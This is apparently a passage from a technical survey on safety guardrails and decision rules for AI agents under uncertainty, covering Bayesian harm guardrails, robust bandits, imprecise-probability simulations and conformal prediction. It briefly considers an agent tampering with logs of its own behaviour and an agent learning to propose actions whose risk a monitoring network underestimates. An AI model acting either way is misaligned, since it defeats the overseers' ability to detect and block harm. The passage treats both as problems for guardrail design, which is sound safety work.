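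Data can remove a veto if the agent can collect them safely. Suppose the database agent can try the change on copies of the database, where any harm shows up but affects nobody. One harmless trial cuts the weight of theory D from 0.02 to about 0.002, so the guardrail drops D even with a cutoff of 0.01. Theory C gives each harmless trial a probability of 0.8, so its weight falls more slowly. The guardrail drops C after three harmless trials with a cutoff of 0.05 and after ten with a cutoff of 0.01. The highest remaining probability of harm is then 0.01, and the agent may make the change.

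Without copies or some other safe test, the agent may never learn that an action it avoids is harmless. A theory might agree with the true theory about every action the agent has tried and predict disaster only for the one it avoids. Data from the permitted actions then never reduce that theory's weight relative to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

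The same persistence can be useful when an agent might tamper with the records of its own behaviour. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the logs record harm. Both predict the same data as long as the logs are accurate, so their relative weights do not change, and a low enough cutoff will almost certainly keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the logs as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data distinguish the theories.

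All this assumes that the agent can calculate the weights. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, and they ask how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The guardrail requires a list that contains a complete and correct theory, which is hard to satisfy when the agent's environment includes people and other AI systems. Vanessa Kosoy's approach requires less because each hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) assigns each arm a credal set of outcome distributions instead of a single distribution. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but must learn which one is true. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and then an imagined opponent called nature chooses any distribution from that arm's set.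 Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

One of her examples is a system that sets a city's traffic lights. The total number of leisure trips residents make is steady, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the total and leaves the split open. The system can learn the total from experience and prepare for the worst split.

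Later papers call these problems *robust bandits*. Let $h^*(x)$ be the true credal set for arm $x$ and let $r$ be the reward. The benchmark is the best worst-case value that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis:

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[r].$$

The *learning regret* over $T$ rounds is the shortfall from that benchmark,

$$R_T = T V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

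Minimax regret, by contrast, compares the available actions in a single decision.

The main results bound learning regret by a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is ten times larger, so the bound on average regret per round is a tenth as large. In the table, $\tilde{O}$ means that constants and logarithmic factors are left out.

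| Work | Problem | Bound | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | bandits with linear structure | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ | not given |
| Appel and Kosoy | the same, with better dependence on the number of unknown parameters | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ | not given |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ | not given |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear bandits with ball-shaped sets of arms and outcomes | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ | yes |

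The middle two rows come from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). For tasks with several steps, the best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. The last row comes from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which also shows that no learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$ when they gave it their notes.

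### Low learning regret can still mean low reward

Suppose the database agent handles 1,000 changes, and the true hypothesis specifies only that the probability of a fault is between 0.05 and 0.40 for each change. Handing over has the best worst case, 3 units per change, so the benchmark is 3,000 units. An agent that always hands over has no learning regret. But if the probability is 0.05 every time, running each change immediately would yield 8,000 units on average.

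The agent's list of hypotheses determines how much of the missing 5,000 it must capture. Appel and Kosoy point out that more than one hypothesis can be true of the same environment. The hypothesis that the probability is always 0.05 is also true here, and its benchmark is 8 per change. If the list includes it, an agent with low learning regret under every hypothesis on the list must earn close to 8. A designer can therefore hold a worst-case learner to a higher benchmark by adding narrow hypotheses to the wide ones, though a longer list may take longer to learn.

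A more demanding benchmark would be the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it for tasks with many steps because earlier work found cases in which regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of the task. For single-step choices from a short list, such as the database agent's five actions, a standard algorithm called Exp3 does well against it. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3 also efficiently solves robust bandits with finitely many arms. The new theory therefore matters mainly when there are too many actions to list or when each decision affects later ones.

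An agent with low learning regret can also cause serious harm while it learns. In Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it believes nature can produce. This region starts almost empty. The learner first tries any arm for which the region contains no outcome, then picks the arm with the best worst case inside the region. Its estimates are favourable because the region leaves out dangers the learner hasn't encountered. If the arm's results fall inside the region, it does about as well as expected. If they fall outside, the learner enlarges the region, which it needs to do only about $\log T$ times.

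The bandit learner finds out about dangers by encountering them, which is acceptable for traffic delays but not for an action that permanently destroys data. The definition of learning regret assumes that the agent can always play the next round. A guardrail instead starts with a full list of dangers and removes one only when the evidence counts against it.

The bounds also grow with the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. Suppose one outcome would lose 10,000 units and the bound on total shortfall after $T$ rounds were 10,000 × $\sqrt{T}$. The agent would need 100 million rounds before the bound on its average shortfall fell to 1 unit.

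### When finding the best worst case is too hard

Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm requires the sets of arms and outcomes to be balls, meaning circles, spheres or their equivalents in more dimensions. They show that several small changes make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, a shape like a triangle or a tetrahedron. This is a natural case for a designer because the probability distributions over a finite list of three or more outcomes form a simplex. Replacing the ball of arms with a general flat-faced shape also makes the problem NP-hard, as does allowing a more complex relationship between the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

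In these cases, the main difficulty is finding the arm with the best worst case, which is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. An agent that chooses from a large space of actions may therefore be unable to apply Γ-maximin exactly, even if its designer considers it the right rule. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the arm is easy but learning is still hard.

### The Ambiguity Dilemma

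We can learn little from long-run bounds about an agent's first few hundred decisions. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024) compared precise agents with agents that have credal sets over that short run. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, summarises the simulations. In each game, an agent watched four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and could then bet on the fifth. A price $\delta$ between 0 and 1 was drawn at random. A bet on heads won $1-\delta$ or lost $\delta$, a bet on tails won $\delta$ or lost $1-\delta$, and abstaining paid nothing. The agent played 1,000 games with the same coin and remembered all the tosses.

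The precise agent began by treating every bias as equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, its probability for heads was $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Each of the other agents used a credal set and one of nine decision rules. The precise agent earned more on average than any of them. Its advantage was clearest for coins that landed heads 10% or 90% of the time. Some of the other agents matched it on less biased coins, but none beat it.

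*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with 1,000 tests for each of five coin biases. The probabilities of heads in the credal set initially ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses they ranged from $(k+1)/(n+100)$ to $(k+99)/(n+100)$.

Suppose 24 of 25 tosses have landed heads and the price is 0.55. The precise agent's probability for heads is about 0.93, so it bets on heads. In the credal set, the probability for heads still ranges from 0.20 to 0.98. An agent using Γ-maximin or minimax regret abstains. Interval dominance permits all three options, so an agent using it chooses at random. A Hurwicz agent with a pessimism index of 0.25 bets on heads.

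For a coin that landed heads 90% of the time, the agents made these choices on average in 1,000 games:

| Agent | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, index 0.25 | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Hurwicz, index 0.75 | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Γ-maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

An agent that knew the bias would have bet on heads in about 900 games. Among the agents with credal sets, the Hurwicz agent with the lower index earned the most and the Γ-maximin agent the least. The interval-dominance agent did about as badly as the Γ-maximin agent, because its rule left it to choose at random in 77 games.

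The precise agent was the least likely to end with a net loss, because its early winnings covered its later losses. Abstaining did not protect agents from this outcome. Agents using minimax regret or the more pessimistic Hurwicz rule did almost as well as the precise agent, while those using interval dominance did by far the worst. Combining evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory instead narrowed the ranges slightly faster but made no detectable difference to earnings.

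Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that a designer must choose between representing ignorance well and deciding well, which they call the Ambiguity Dilemma. The result holds for the credal set they used, but much of it comes from how slowly that set's range narrows with evidence. Each end of the range is weighted as if the agent had already seen 100 tosses, with 99 heads at one end and 99 tails at the other. A set can start with the same range, 0.01 to 0.99, and narrow much faster if each end has the weight of only one earlier toss. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, its range would be about 0.92 to 0.96, and every rule in the table would bet on heads at a price of 0.55. A defender of the slower set could reply that 25 tosses are too few to justify so narrow a range, but the disagreement is then about how fast beliefs should change.

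The game also makes caution look worse than it would in many decisions about harm. No bet could lose more than 1 unit, new evidence arrived before every decision, and agents that abstained still saw every toss. The precise agent also had an advantage because it spread its belief evenly over the possible biases, and the test used coins from across that whole range. The simulations are good evidence against using Γ-maximin for frequent decisions with small stakes, such as routine database changes that the agent can undo, but they have little bearing on a single decision that could destroy the data.

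### Does α-cut updating help?

An agent might close the gap by using the α-cut rule, which drops any distribution that assigned the evidence less than $\alpha$ times the highest probability assigned by any distribution in the set. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule in the coin game with $\alpha$ = 0.75 and the more optimistic Hurwicz rule. It found no significant difference in earnings between α-cut and ordinary updating.

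In this version, the agent cuts the set separately for each bet. For a bet on heads, its range runs from 0.75 times the highest probability of heads to that highest probability, and the range for tails is set the same way. After eight heads in nine tosses, the range is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails. Even the lower ends add up to more than 1, so the two ranges can't both be right, and the agent gains little from the cut. At a price of 0.7, the precise agent bets on heads, while the agents with ordinary and α-cut updating both bet on tails.

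The separate cuts can also produce a sure loss. After three heads and one tail, the ranges are about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. If a ticket that pays 1 on heads and a ticket that pays 1 on tails each cost 0.6, the agent buys both and loses 0.2 for certain. The agent in Peden and colleagues' example uses the Hurwicz rule, which can lead to a sure loss even without α-cuts when the agent evaluates each ticket separately. But with these cuts, an agent using Γ-maximin would also buy both tickets, although that rule normally prevents sure losses.

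Peden and colleagues also find that the agent can stop learning. Suppose it begins with a range from 0 to 1 and the coin always lands heads. The range narrows to 0.75 to 1 after one toss and is the same after 200. Ordinary updating would leave the range at 0 to 1, so the cut helps, but only on the first toss.

Much of this comes from applying the cut to one outcome at a time. If the agent applies it to the whole record, 200 heads in a row rule out a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, because such a coin would almost never produce that run. Only biases above about 0.9986 remain. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the same cut would narrow the slow credal set's range from 0.20–0.98 to about 0.92–0.98, provided that all its members carry the weight of 100 earlier tosses. The agent can use that one set for every bet, which removes the sure loss under Γ-maximin. The 2025 test therefore counts against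 the version of the rule that cuts on one outcome at a time, but it doesn't show how well a cut on the whole record would perform. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail already uses the whole record, because its weights are based on all the data.

A high cutoff is still dangerous when the outcome is harm. With $\alpha$ = 0.75, a single head makes the agent drop the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Similarly, if one of its theories gives an action no chance of harm, a single harmless trial makes the agent drop every theory that puts the probability of harm above 25%. A cutoff of 0.05 would keep every theory that puts that probability at 95% or less. Bets made before and after a cut can also add up to a sure loss, so an agent that uses α-cuts needs a record of its earlier commitments.

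## What does a conformal prediction set say about the probability of harm?

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail limits the risk of an action only if the agent's list of theories includes the true one. Conformal prediction needs no such list. Its sets contain the true outcome with the stated frequency across many cases, even if the underlying predictor is badly wrong, but that frequency is not the probability of harm in a particular case.

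### From past errors to a set of outcomes

Suppose the database agent has a model that predicts whether the harm from a change will be none, minor, major or catastrophic. It also has a record of the harm from 49 past changes that were not in the model's training data. The designer picks a *nonconformity score* $s(x, y)$, which is high if outcome $y$ would be unusual for a change with features $x$. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to $y$.

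The agent first scores each past change using the harm that actually followed. It then takes each possible outcome of the new change in turn, scores it, and counts the past cases that scored at least as high. With $n$ past cases and scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the outcome's *plausibility value* is

$$\mathrm{pl}(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x, y)\}}{n + 1}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the new case. The prediction set contains every outcome whose value exceeds $\alpha$, which here is the error rate the designer accepts.

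| Harm | Past cases at least as strange | Plausibility | In the 95% set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 50/50 = 1 | yes | 0 |
| Minor | 19 | 20/50 = 0.40 | yes | 1 |
| Major | 3 | 4/50 = 0.08 | yes | 20 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 1/50 = 0.02 | no | 500 |

The plausibility values are ranks, not probabilities, and they add up to 1.5. Even an outcome stranger than every case in the record gets 1/50, which is the lowest possible value until the agent has more cases.

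The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the 49 past changes and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of the 50 is as probable as any other, then the score of the true outcome is equally likely to take any rank. Leaving ties aside, it is one of the two strangest with probability 2/50. Only those two ranks give a value of 0.05 or less, so the set contains the true outcome with probability 0.96. In general,

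$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C_\alpha(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C_\alpha$ is the prediction set. This is *marginal coverage*. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but a record that ends before a major upgrade may not be exchangeable with later changes, and an agent's own choices can break the condition too.

Methods that rely on a single probability model often lack this guarantee. In *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, Cella and Martin (2020) simulated 90% prediction intervals from a flexible Bayesian model. With 20 observations, the intervals contained the next value 88% of the time for normally distributed data, but only 73% for data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme values. With 40 observations, the figure for Cauchy data was still only 85%.

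Marginal coverage holds for any score, including a useless one. If the score were the same for every outcome and every change, all four values would be 1 and the set would always include every outcome. A better score gives smaller sets. The designer must choose the score without looking at the 49 recorded outcomes, because trying several scores and keeping the most reassuring result would void the guarantee.

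### Two ways to build a credal set

The simplest way to turn a prediction set into a set of probability distributions is to include every distribution that gives the prediction set a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. For the database change, catastrophe then has a probability of at most 0.05, and the agent knows nothing about how the rest is divided between the other outcomes. The worst distribution puts 0.95 on major harm and 0.05 on catastrophe, so the upper expected loss is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 44, and the upper probability of major harm or worse is 1.

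This translation discards the difference between minor harm at 0.40 and major harm at 0.08. It also makes the upper expected loss depend on the coverage level. At 98% the prediction set is the same, but the upper expected loss falls to 29.6. At 92% the set shrinks to no harm and minor harm, and the upper expected loss is 40.92.

Cella and Martin use all the plausibility values. They define the upper probability of a set of outcomes $A$ as the value of its most plausible member,

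$$\overline{P}(A) = \max_{y \in A} \mathrm{pl}(y),$$

and the credal set contains every distribution that stays within this bound for every $A$. The upper probability of major harm or worse is therefore 0.08. It is not 0.10, because the bound takes the larger of the two values and does not add them. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* proves that this credal set is what results from applying the first translation at every level at once.

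To find the upper expected loss, the agent gives the worst outcome as much probability as it can, then the next worst, and so on. Catastrophe can have 0.02. Major harm and catastrophe together can have 0.08, which leaves 0.06 for major harm. All three kinds of harm together can have 0.40, which leaves 0.32 for minor harm. The remaining 0.60 goes to no harm:

$$0.02 \times 500 + 0.06 \times 20 + 0.32 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0 = 10 + 1.2 + 0.32 = 11.52.$$

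This is about a quarter of the figure from the first translation, and both come from the same 49 cases. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (Caprio, 2025) lists upper and lower expected losses of this kind among the main benefits of using conformal prediction to obtain a credal set.

Most of the upper expected loss of 11.52 is due to the short record. Catastrophe contributes 10 units because, with only 49 cases, its value cannot fall below 0.02. With 4,999 cases, none as strange as a catastrophe, it would contribute 0.1. When "none" has a value of 1, the lower expected loss is 0 however long the record is, because assigning probability 1 to no harm satisfies the bounds. The method can therefore give an upper limit on the probability of harm, but it gives a lower limit above 0 only when the most plausible outcome is itself harmful.

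### When every outcome looks strange

The construction requires the largest plausibility value to equal 1. One of the four outcomes must occur, so their probabilities sum to 1, and no distribution could satisfy the bound if the largest value were 0.9. The largest value is usually 1 when outcomes are continuous, but it can be lower when there is only a short list of severities.

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, describe two ways to correct values whose maximum is below 1. One divides every value by the largest. The other raises only the largest to 1, which gives a smaller credal set, and they call it more efficient. Neither method lowers any value, so marginal coverage still holds.

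The efficient repair, which raises the largest value to 1, can be dangerous for an agent that guards against harm. Suppose the model is usually confident, but for an unfamiliar change it gives no harm a probability of 0.28 and each of the three harmful outcomes 0.24. All four outcomes then look stranger than almost anything in the record, and their values might be 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The 95% set is empty, which is a warning that the change is unlike the earlier ones. Yet the repair produces a credal set in which the upper probability of any harm is 0.02. Dividing all four values by the largest would make that upper probability 0.5.

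*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* uses the efficient repair and acknowledges that it removes the warning, but notes that the original largest value can be reported separately. A designer who uses this repair should always report that value and have the agent treat a low one as a sign that the record does not apply.

### What an upper probability of 0.08 guarantees

Cella and Martin prove a property they call *strong validity*. For any set of outcomes $A$ and any $\alpha$,

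$$P\big(\overline{P}(A) \le \alpha \text{ and } Y_{n+1} \in A\big) \le \alpha.$$

The proof is that if the true outcome lies in $A$ and $A$ has an upper probability of at most $\alpha$, then the true outcome's plausibility value is at most $\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. They also argue, without a full proof, that no single predictive distribution can have this property unless it depends on the unknown true distribution.

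Strong validity limits how often, across all cases, the agent gives harm a low upper probability and harm follows, but it does not limit how often harm follows among just the cases with a low upper probability. Suppose only 10% of changes get an upper probability of 0.08 or less for major harm. Four in five of those changes could end in major harm without violating the guarantee, because 80% of 10% is 8%. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from an upper probability of 0.08 that at most eight in a hundred changes like this one will cause major harm.

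### The true distribution may lie outside the set

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that the conformal prediction set can be recovered from Cella and Martin's credal set. The prediction set is the credal set's *imprecise highest density region*, the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set assigns probability at least $1 - \alpha$. In the database example, every distribution assigns a probability of at least 0.98 to the harm being none, minor or major. Without major harm, that probability could be as low as 0.92, so the 95% region needs all three outcomes. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* extends the result to the version of conformal prediction used here, in which the model is fixed before the agent scores the past cases.

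The result connects two descriptions of the same information, and an agent can convert either one into the other without losing any of it. It gives no reason to think that the true distribution is in the credal set. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the set contains the true data-generating process, but one of their own examples illustrates why this is too strong. They consider 100 observations, of which 20 are A, 30 are B and 50 are C. The plausibility value of A is 21/101, so the credal set excludes every distribution that gives A more than about 0.208. If the true probability of A were 0.25, about 15% of samples of 100 would contain 20 or fewer A's by chance, and the true distribution would then lie outside the set.

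The same problem affects the figure of 0.02 for catastrophe. If an event has not happened in any of 49 independent trials, an ordinary 95% upper confidence limit for its probability is about 0.06. At 0.06, catastrophe alone would contribute 30 units of expected loss, above the supposed ceiling of 11.52.

This guarantee is weaker, but the agent's set narrows as data arrive. Caprio and colleagues note that conformal prediction seems to start from complete ignorance yet produces an informative credal set, which ordinary updating from complete ignorance does not. They conjecture that this is possible because conformal prediction satisfies only part of the usual coherence requirements for imprecise probabilities.

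### Average coverage can hide the dangerous cases

Suppose 90% of database changes are routine and the prediction set always contains their true outcome. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they involve old tables that few people understand, and the set contains their true outcome only half the time. Average coverage is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95,$$

exactly as promised, but in the hard cases the set misses half the time. If the change in the severity example is a hard one, catastrophe could have a probability of 0.5, since it is the only outcome outside the set. The expected loss would then be at least 250.

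The agent would prefer *conditional coverage*, which requires the same frequency for every kind of case:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C_\alpha(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No method can guarantee $1 - \alpha$ coverage for every exact set of features, under all distributions, and still be informative. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that a method with this guarantee must include, on average, at least $1 - \alpha$ of the outcome space for any case whose exact features have zero probability of recurring. With four severities and $\alpha$ = 0.05, that is an average of at least 3.8 severities. The agent has never seen a case with exactly those features, so its data cannot rule out that the outcome probabilities are quite different there.

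Marginal coverage limits how many cases can have a high miss rate. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives bounds of this kind without assumptions about the distribution. The simplest bound uses Markov's inequality: if the average miss rate is at most 0.05, then at most 0.05/$r$ of cases can have a miss rate of $r$ or more. For $r$ = 0.5 this gives 10%, so the split between routine and hard changes above is the worst that 95% coverage allows. A second bound uses the variance of coverage between cases, which engineers can estimate from data. If the average miss rate is 0.05 and its standard deviation between cases is also 0.05, then at most about 1.2% of cases can have a miss rate of 0.5 or more.

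If the designer can recognise hard cases in advance, the agent can run the procedure separately on them. The guarantee then holds for hard cases as a group, provided that they are exchangeable with each other. But a record of 49 changes would contain only about five hard ones. With five past cases, no p-value can fall below 1/6, so the 95% set would always contain all four severities. The agent needs at least 19 past cases of a given kind before it can exclude any outcome at that level.

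Marginal coverage is also an average over possible records of past changes, some of which are unrepresentative by chance. About 4% of records of 49 changes would produce 95% sets with long-run coverage below 90%, even if every future change came from the same source as the record.

### Conformal prediction with distributions as the outcomes

An agent could apply the conformal procedure to the probability distribution itself. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, assume that each past case comes with its true distribution over outcomes. The score is the distance between that distribution and the one the model predicted, and the credal set contains every distribution close enough to the new prediction. For example, if the model gives a change a fault probability of 0.10 and the procedure sets the allowed distance at 0.08, the set contains fault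 probabilities from 0.02 to 0.18. The credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, a guarantee much closer to what a decision rule for credal sets assumes.

The guarantee is still an average over cases. Suppose the set contains the true distribution 90% of the time and the agent makes a change only if the upper probability of harm is at most 0.05. The agent could make a harmful change in up to 14.5% of cases, which is the 10% where the set misses the true distribution plus 5% of the other 90%.

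The larger obstacle is the data. Javanmardi and colleagues used a dataset of 3,113 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had labelled according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They calibrated their method on 500 pairs and tested it on another 500, and average coverage over ten random splits met or exceeded the target. The share of people who choose a label is a reasonable thing to predict for a question about language. But if 30 out of 100 engineers expect a change to fail, that share describes their opinions, and the change doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing.

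A company usually observes a single outcome per change. Javanmardi and colleagues simulated this case by treating the one observed outcome as if it were the whole distribution. The sets still contained the true distribution often enough in almost all scenarios, because noisy labels increase the distances, which widens the sets. A formal guarantee requires a limit on how much the noise can alter the scores, and they leave open how to choose that limit.

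When the true distribution for each case is known, researchers can also check directly whether the credal set for that case contains it. *probly* (2026) treats this as a fundamental property of a credal set, and uses data with known distributions to compare credal predictors and to measure the gap between marginal and conditional coverage.

A credal set that contains the true distribution solves the problem of hard cases. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) give an example in which outcome A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The prediction set {A, B} then has at least 90% coverage in that individual case. They call it unrealistic to assume that every credal set contains the true distribution. Their alternative again uses past cases with known distributions, and guarantees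 that coverage in the individual case reaches the target with high probability. This is compatible with the impossibility result because it allows coverage to fall short in a small share of cases.

Other methods calibrate against a model instead of the world. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) choose the width of a small model's credal set to limit how far, on average, it underestimates risks relative to a larger model's estimates. They also describe earlier work whose sets are guaranteed to include the larger model's distribution. Either approach can reduce the computation an agent needs, but if the larger model is wrong about catastrophes, the guarantee passes its error on to the smaller one.

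For outcomes measured on a scale, such as minutes of downtime, *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a credal set built from a Bayesian model and takes the lowest and highest plausible limits of its prediction intervals. It then measures how far past outcomes fell outside these limits and uses the result to adjust both limits by the same amount. If the credal set gives 5 to 30 minutes and the adjustment is 4, the final interval is 1 to 34 minutes. The method guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the final interval contains the outcome at least as often as the target rate, averaged over cases. This does not imply that the credal set contains the true distribution. Coverage in each individual case approaches the target only as data accumulate, and only if the Bayesian model is correct.

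The credal step is meant to widen the interval where data are scarce. Cabezas and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, and it met its 90% target on all of them. On the dataset with the largest effect, intervals averaged 64% longer for unusual cases than for ordinary ones, compared with 36% longer under a standard conformal method. On another dataset, they were 4% shorter for unusual cases, so a designer cannot assume the interval will widen whenever the agent meets something new.

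## Which action does a conformal prediction set justify?

The database agent still has to turn a conformal prediction set into an action. One way, called here the *worst-in-set rule*, is to take the action whose worst result among the outcomes in the set is best. This rule ignores every outcome outside the set, including any disasters. Whether that is a mistake depends on the agent's objective.

### The best result the agent can promise

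Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, defend the rule for an agent that wants the best result it can guarantee with probability $1-\alpha$. Let $u(a,y)$ be the utility of action $a$ if the outcome is $y$. For a case with features $x$, the agent picks an action $a(x)$ and a *certificate* $\nu(x)$, which is a level of utility it promises to reach. It wants its certificates to be as high as possible on average while breaking at most a share $\alpha$ of its promises:

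$$\max_{a(\cdot),\,\nu(\cdot)} E[\nu(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This is an averaged form of *value at risk*, a measure from finance. An action's value at risk is the highest utility it reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the agent knows nothing except its prediction sets $C(x)$ and their marginal coverage. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for $\alpha$ below one half, the worst-in-set rule is then minimax optimal, meaning that it does best against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage:

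$$a(x) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y).$$

Whatever action the agent takes, that action's worst outcome in the set could be certain to occur without violating coverage. The agent can therefore guarantee at most the highest worst-case utility that any action has over the set. The action with that worst-case utility achieves the bound, because its utility is at least that high whenever the true outcome is in the set.

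The proposition does not show that the rule is the only minimax optimal policy. Nature may also choose which case the agent faces, so only the case with the lowest guaranteed utility counts, and a policy that is somewhat careless in easier cases can be minimax optimal too. The better argument for the rule applies the same reasoning to each set separately.

### A disaster outside the set

Suppose the 95% prediction set for a change is {sound, glitch}, and the only other possible outcome is data loss. The table gives the losses, so lower numbers are better.

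| Action | Sound | Glitch | Data loss | Worst in set | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 51.9 |
| Staged run | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3.35 |

Under the worst-in-set rule, the agent runs the change now, because 2 is less than 3. If the set has 95% coverage, the agent can correctly promise a loss of at most 2 with 95% probability. But it has risked losing 1,000 units to save at most 3. Simeone notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) that such a guarantee limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are.

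Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that minimises expected loss instead. For a prediction set $S$, nature may choose any distribution $Q$ with $Q(S) \ge 1-\alpha$. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the worst loss from action $a$ inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the worst loss outside it. If $Q$ gives the set probability $q$, then

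$$E_Q[\ell(a,Y)] \le q\,\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + (1-q)\,\ell_{\text{out}}(a).$$

The right side changes in a straight line with $q$, so it is largest either at $q = 1$, where it equals $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$, or at $q = 1-\alpha$, where it equals $(1-\alpha)\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$. Nature can reach either value, by making the worst outcome inside the set certain or by giving probability $\alpha$ to the worst outcome outside it. The worst expected loss is the larger of the two:

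$$L_S(a;\alpha) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\{0,\; \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\}.$$

The *penalty rule* chooses the action that minimises this quantity. Running now scores 2 + 0.05 × 998 = 51.9 and staging scores 3 + 0.05 × 7 = 3.35, so the agent stages the change.

The penalty rule is a form of Γ-maximin. The distributions that give $S$ a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ form a credal set, and $L_S(a;\alpha)$ is the upper expected loss of $a$ over that set. Because a loss is a negative payoff, minimising the upper expected loss is the same as maximising the lower expected payoff. The worst-in-set rule is also Γ-maximin, but over the smaller credal set of distributions that give $S$ a probability of 1. It therefore lets the agent treat outcomes outside $S$ as impossible, whereas the penalty rule allows them a probability of up to $\alpha$.

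With this prediction set, the penalty rule would run the change now only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.001. A designer who chose an $\alpha$ that low would probably get a set that includes data loss, and the worst-in-set rule would then also stage the change.

Wang and Dobriban derive their formula for sets that have the stated coverage in each individual case, but they apply it to sets with marginal coverage. The expected loss from staging this particular change could therefore exceed 3.35. If the change is hard and the set misses half the time, the expected loss could be 6.5 for staging and 501 for running now. Marginal coverage still gives a weaker bound, which applies to the agent's loss averaged over cases. That average is at most the average worst loss inside the agent's sets plus $\alpha$ times the largest amount by which a loss outside any set exceeds the worst loss inside it. If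 every set were like this one, an agent that always staged would lose at most 3.35 on average.

### Why not use the model's probabilities?

An agent with reliable probabilities would need neither rule. A forecast is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. An agent that relies only on a calibrated forecast minimises its expected loss by acting as if the forecast were true, a strategy researchers call *best response*.

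But forecasts are often miscalibrated. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, give an example in which an agent loses 1 unit if it protects itself against a storm that doesn't come, and 9 if a storm comes and it is unprotected. If the forecast probability of a storm is 0.15, the agent protects itself. If the true probability is 0.05, protection has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for doing nothing.

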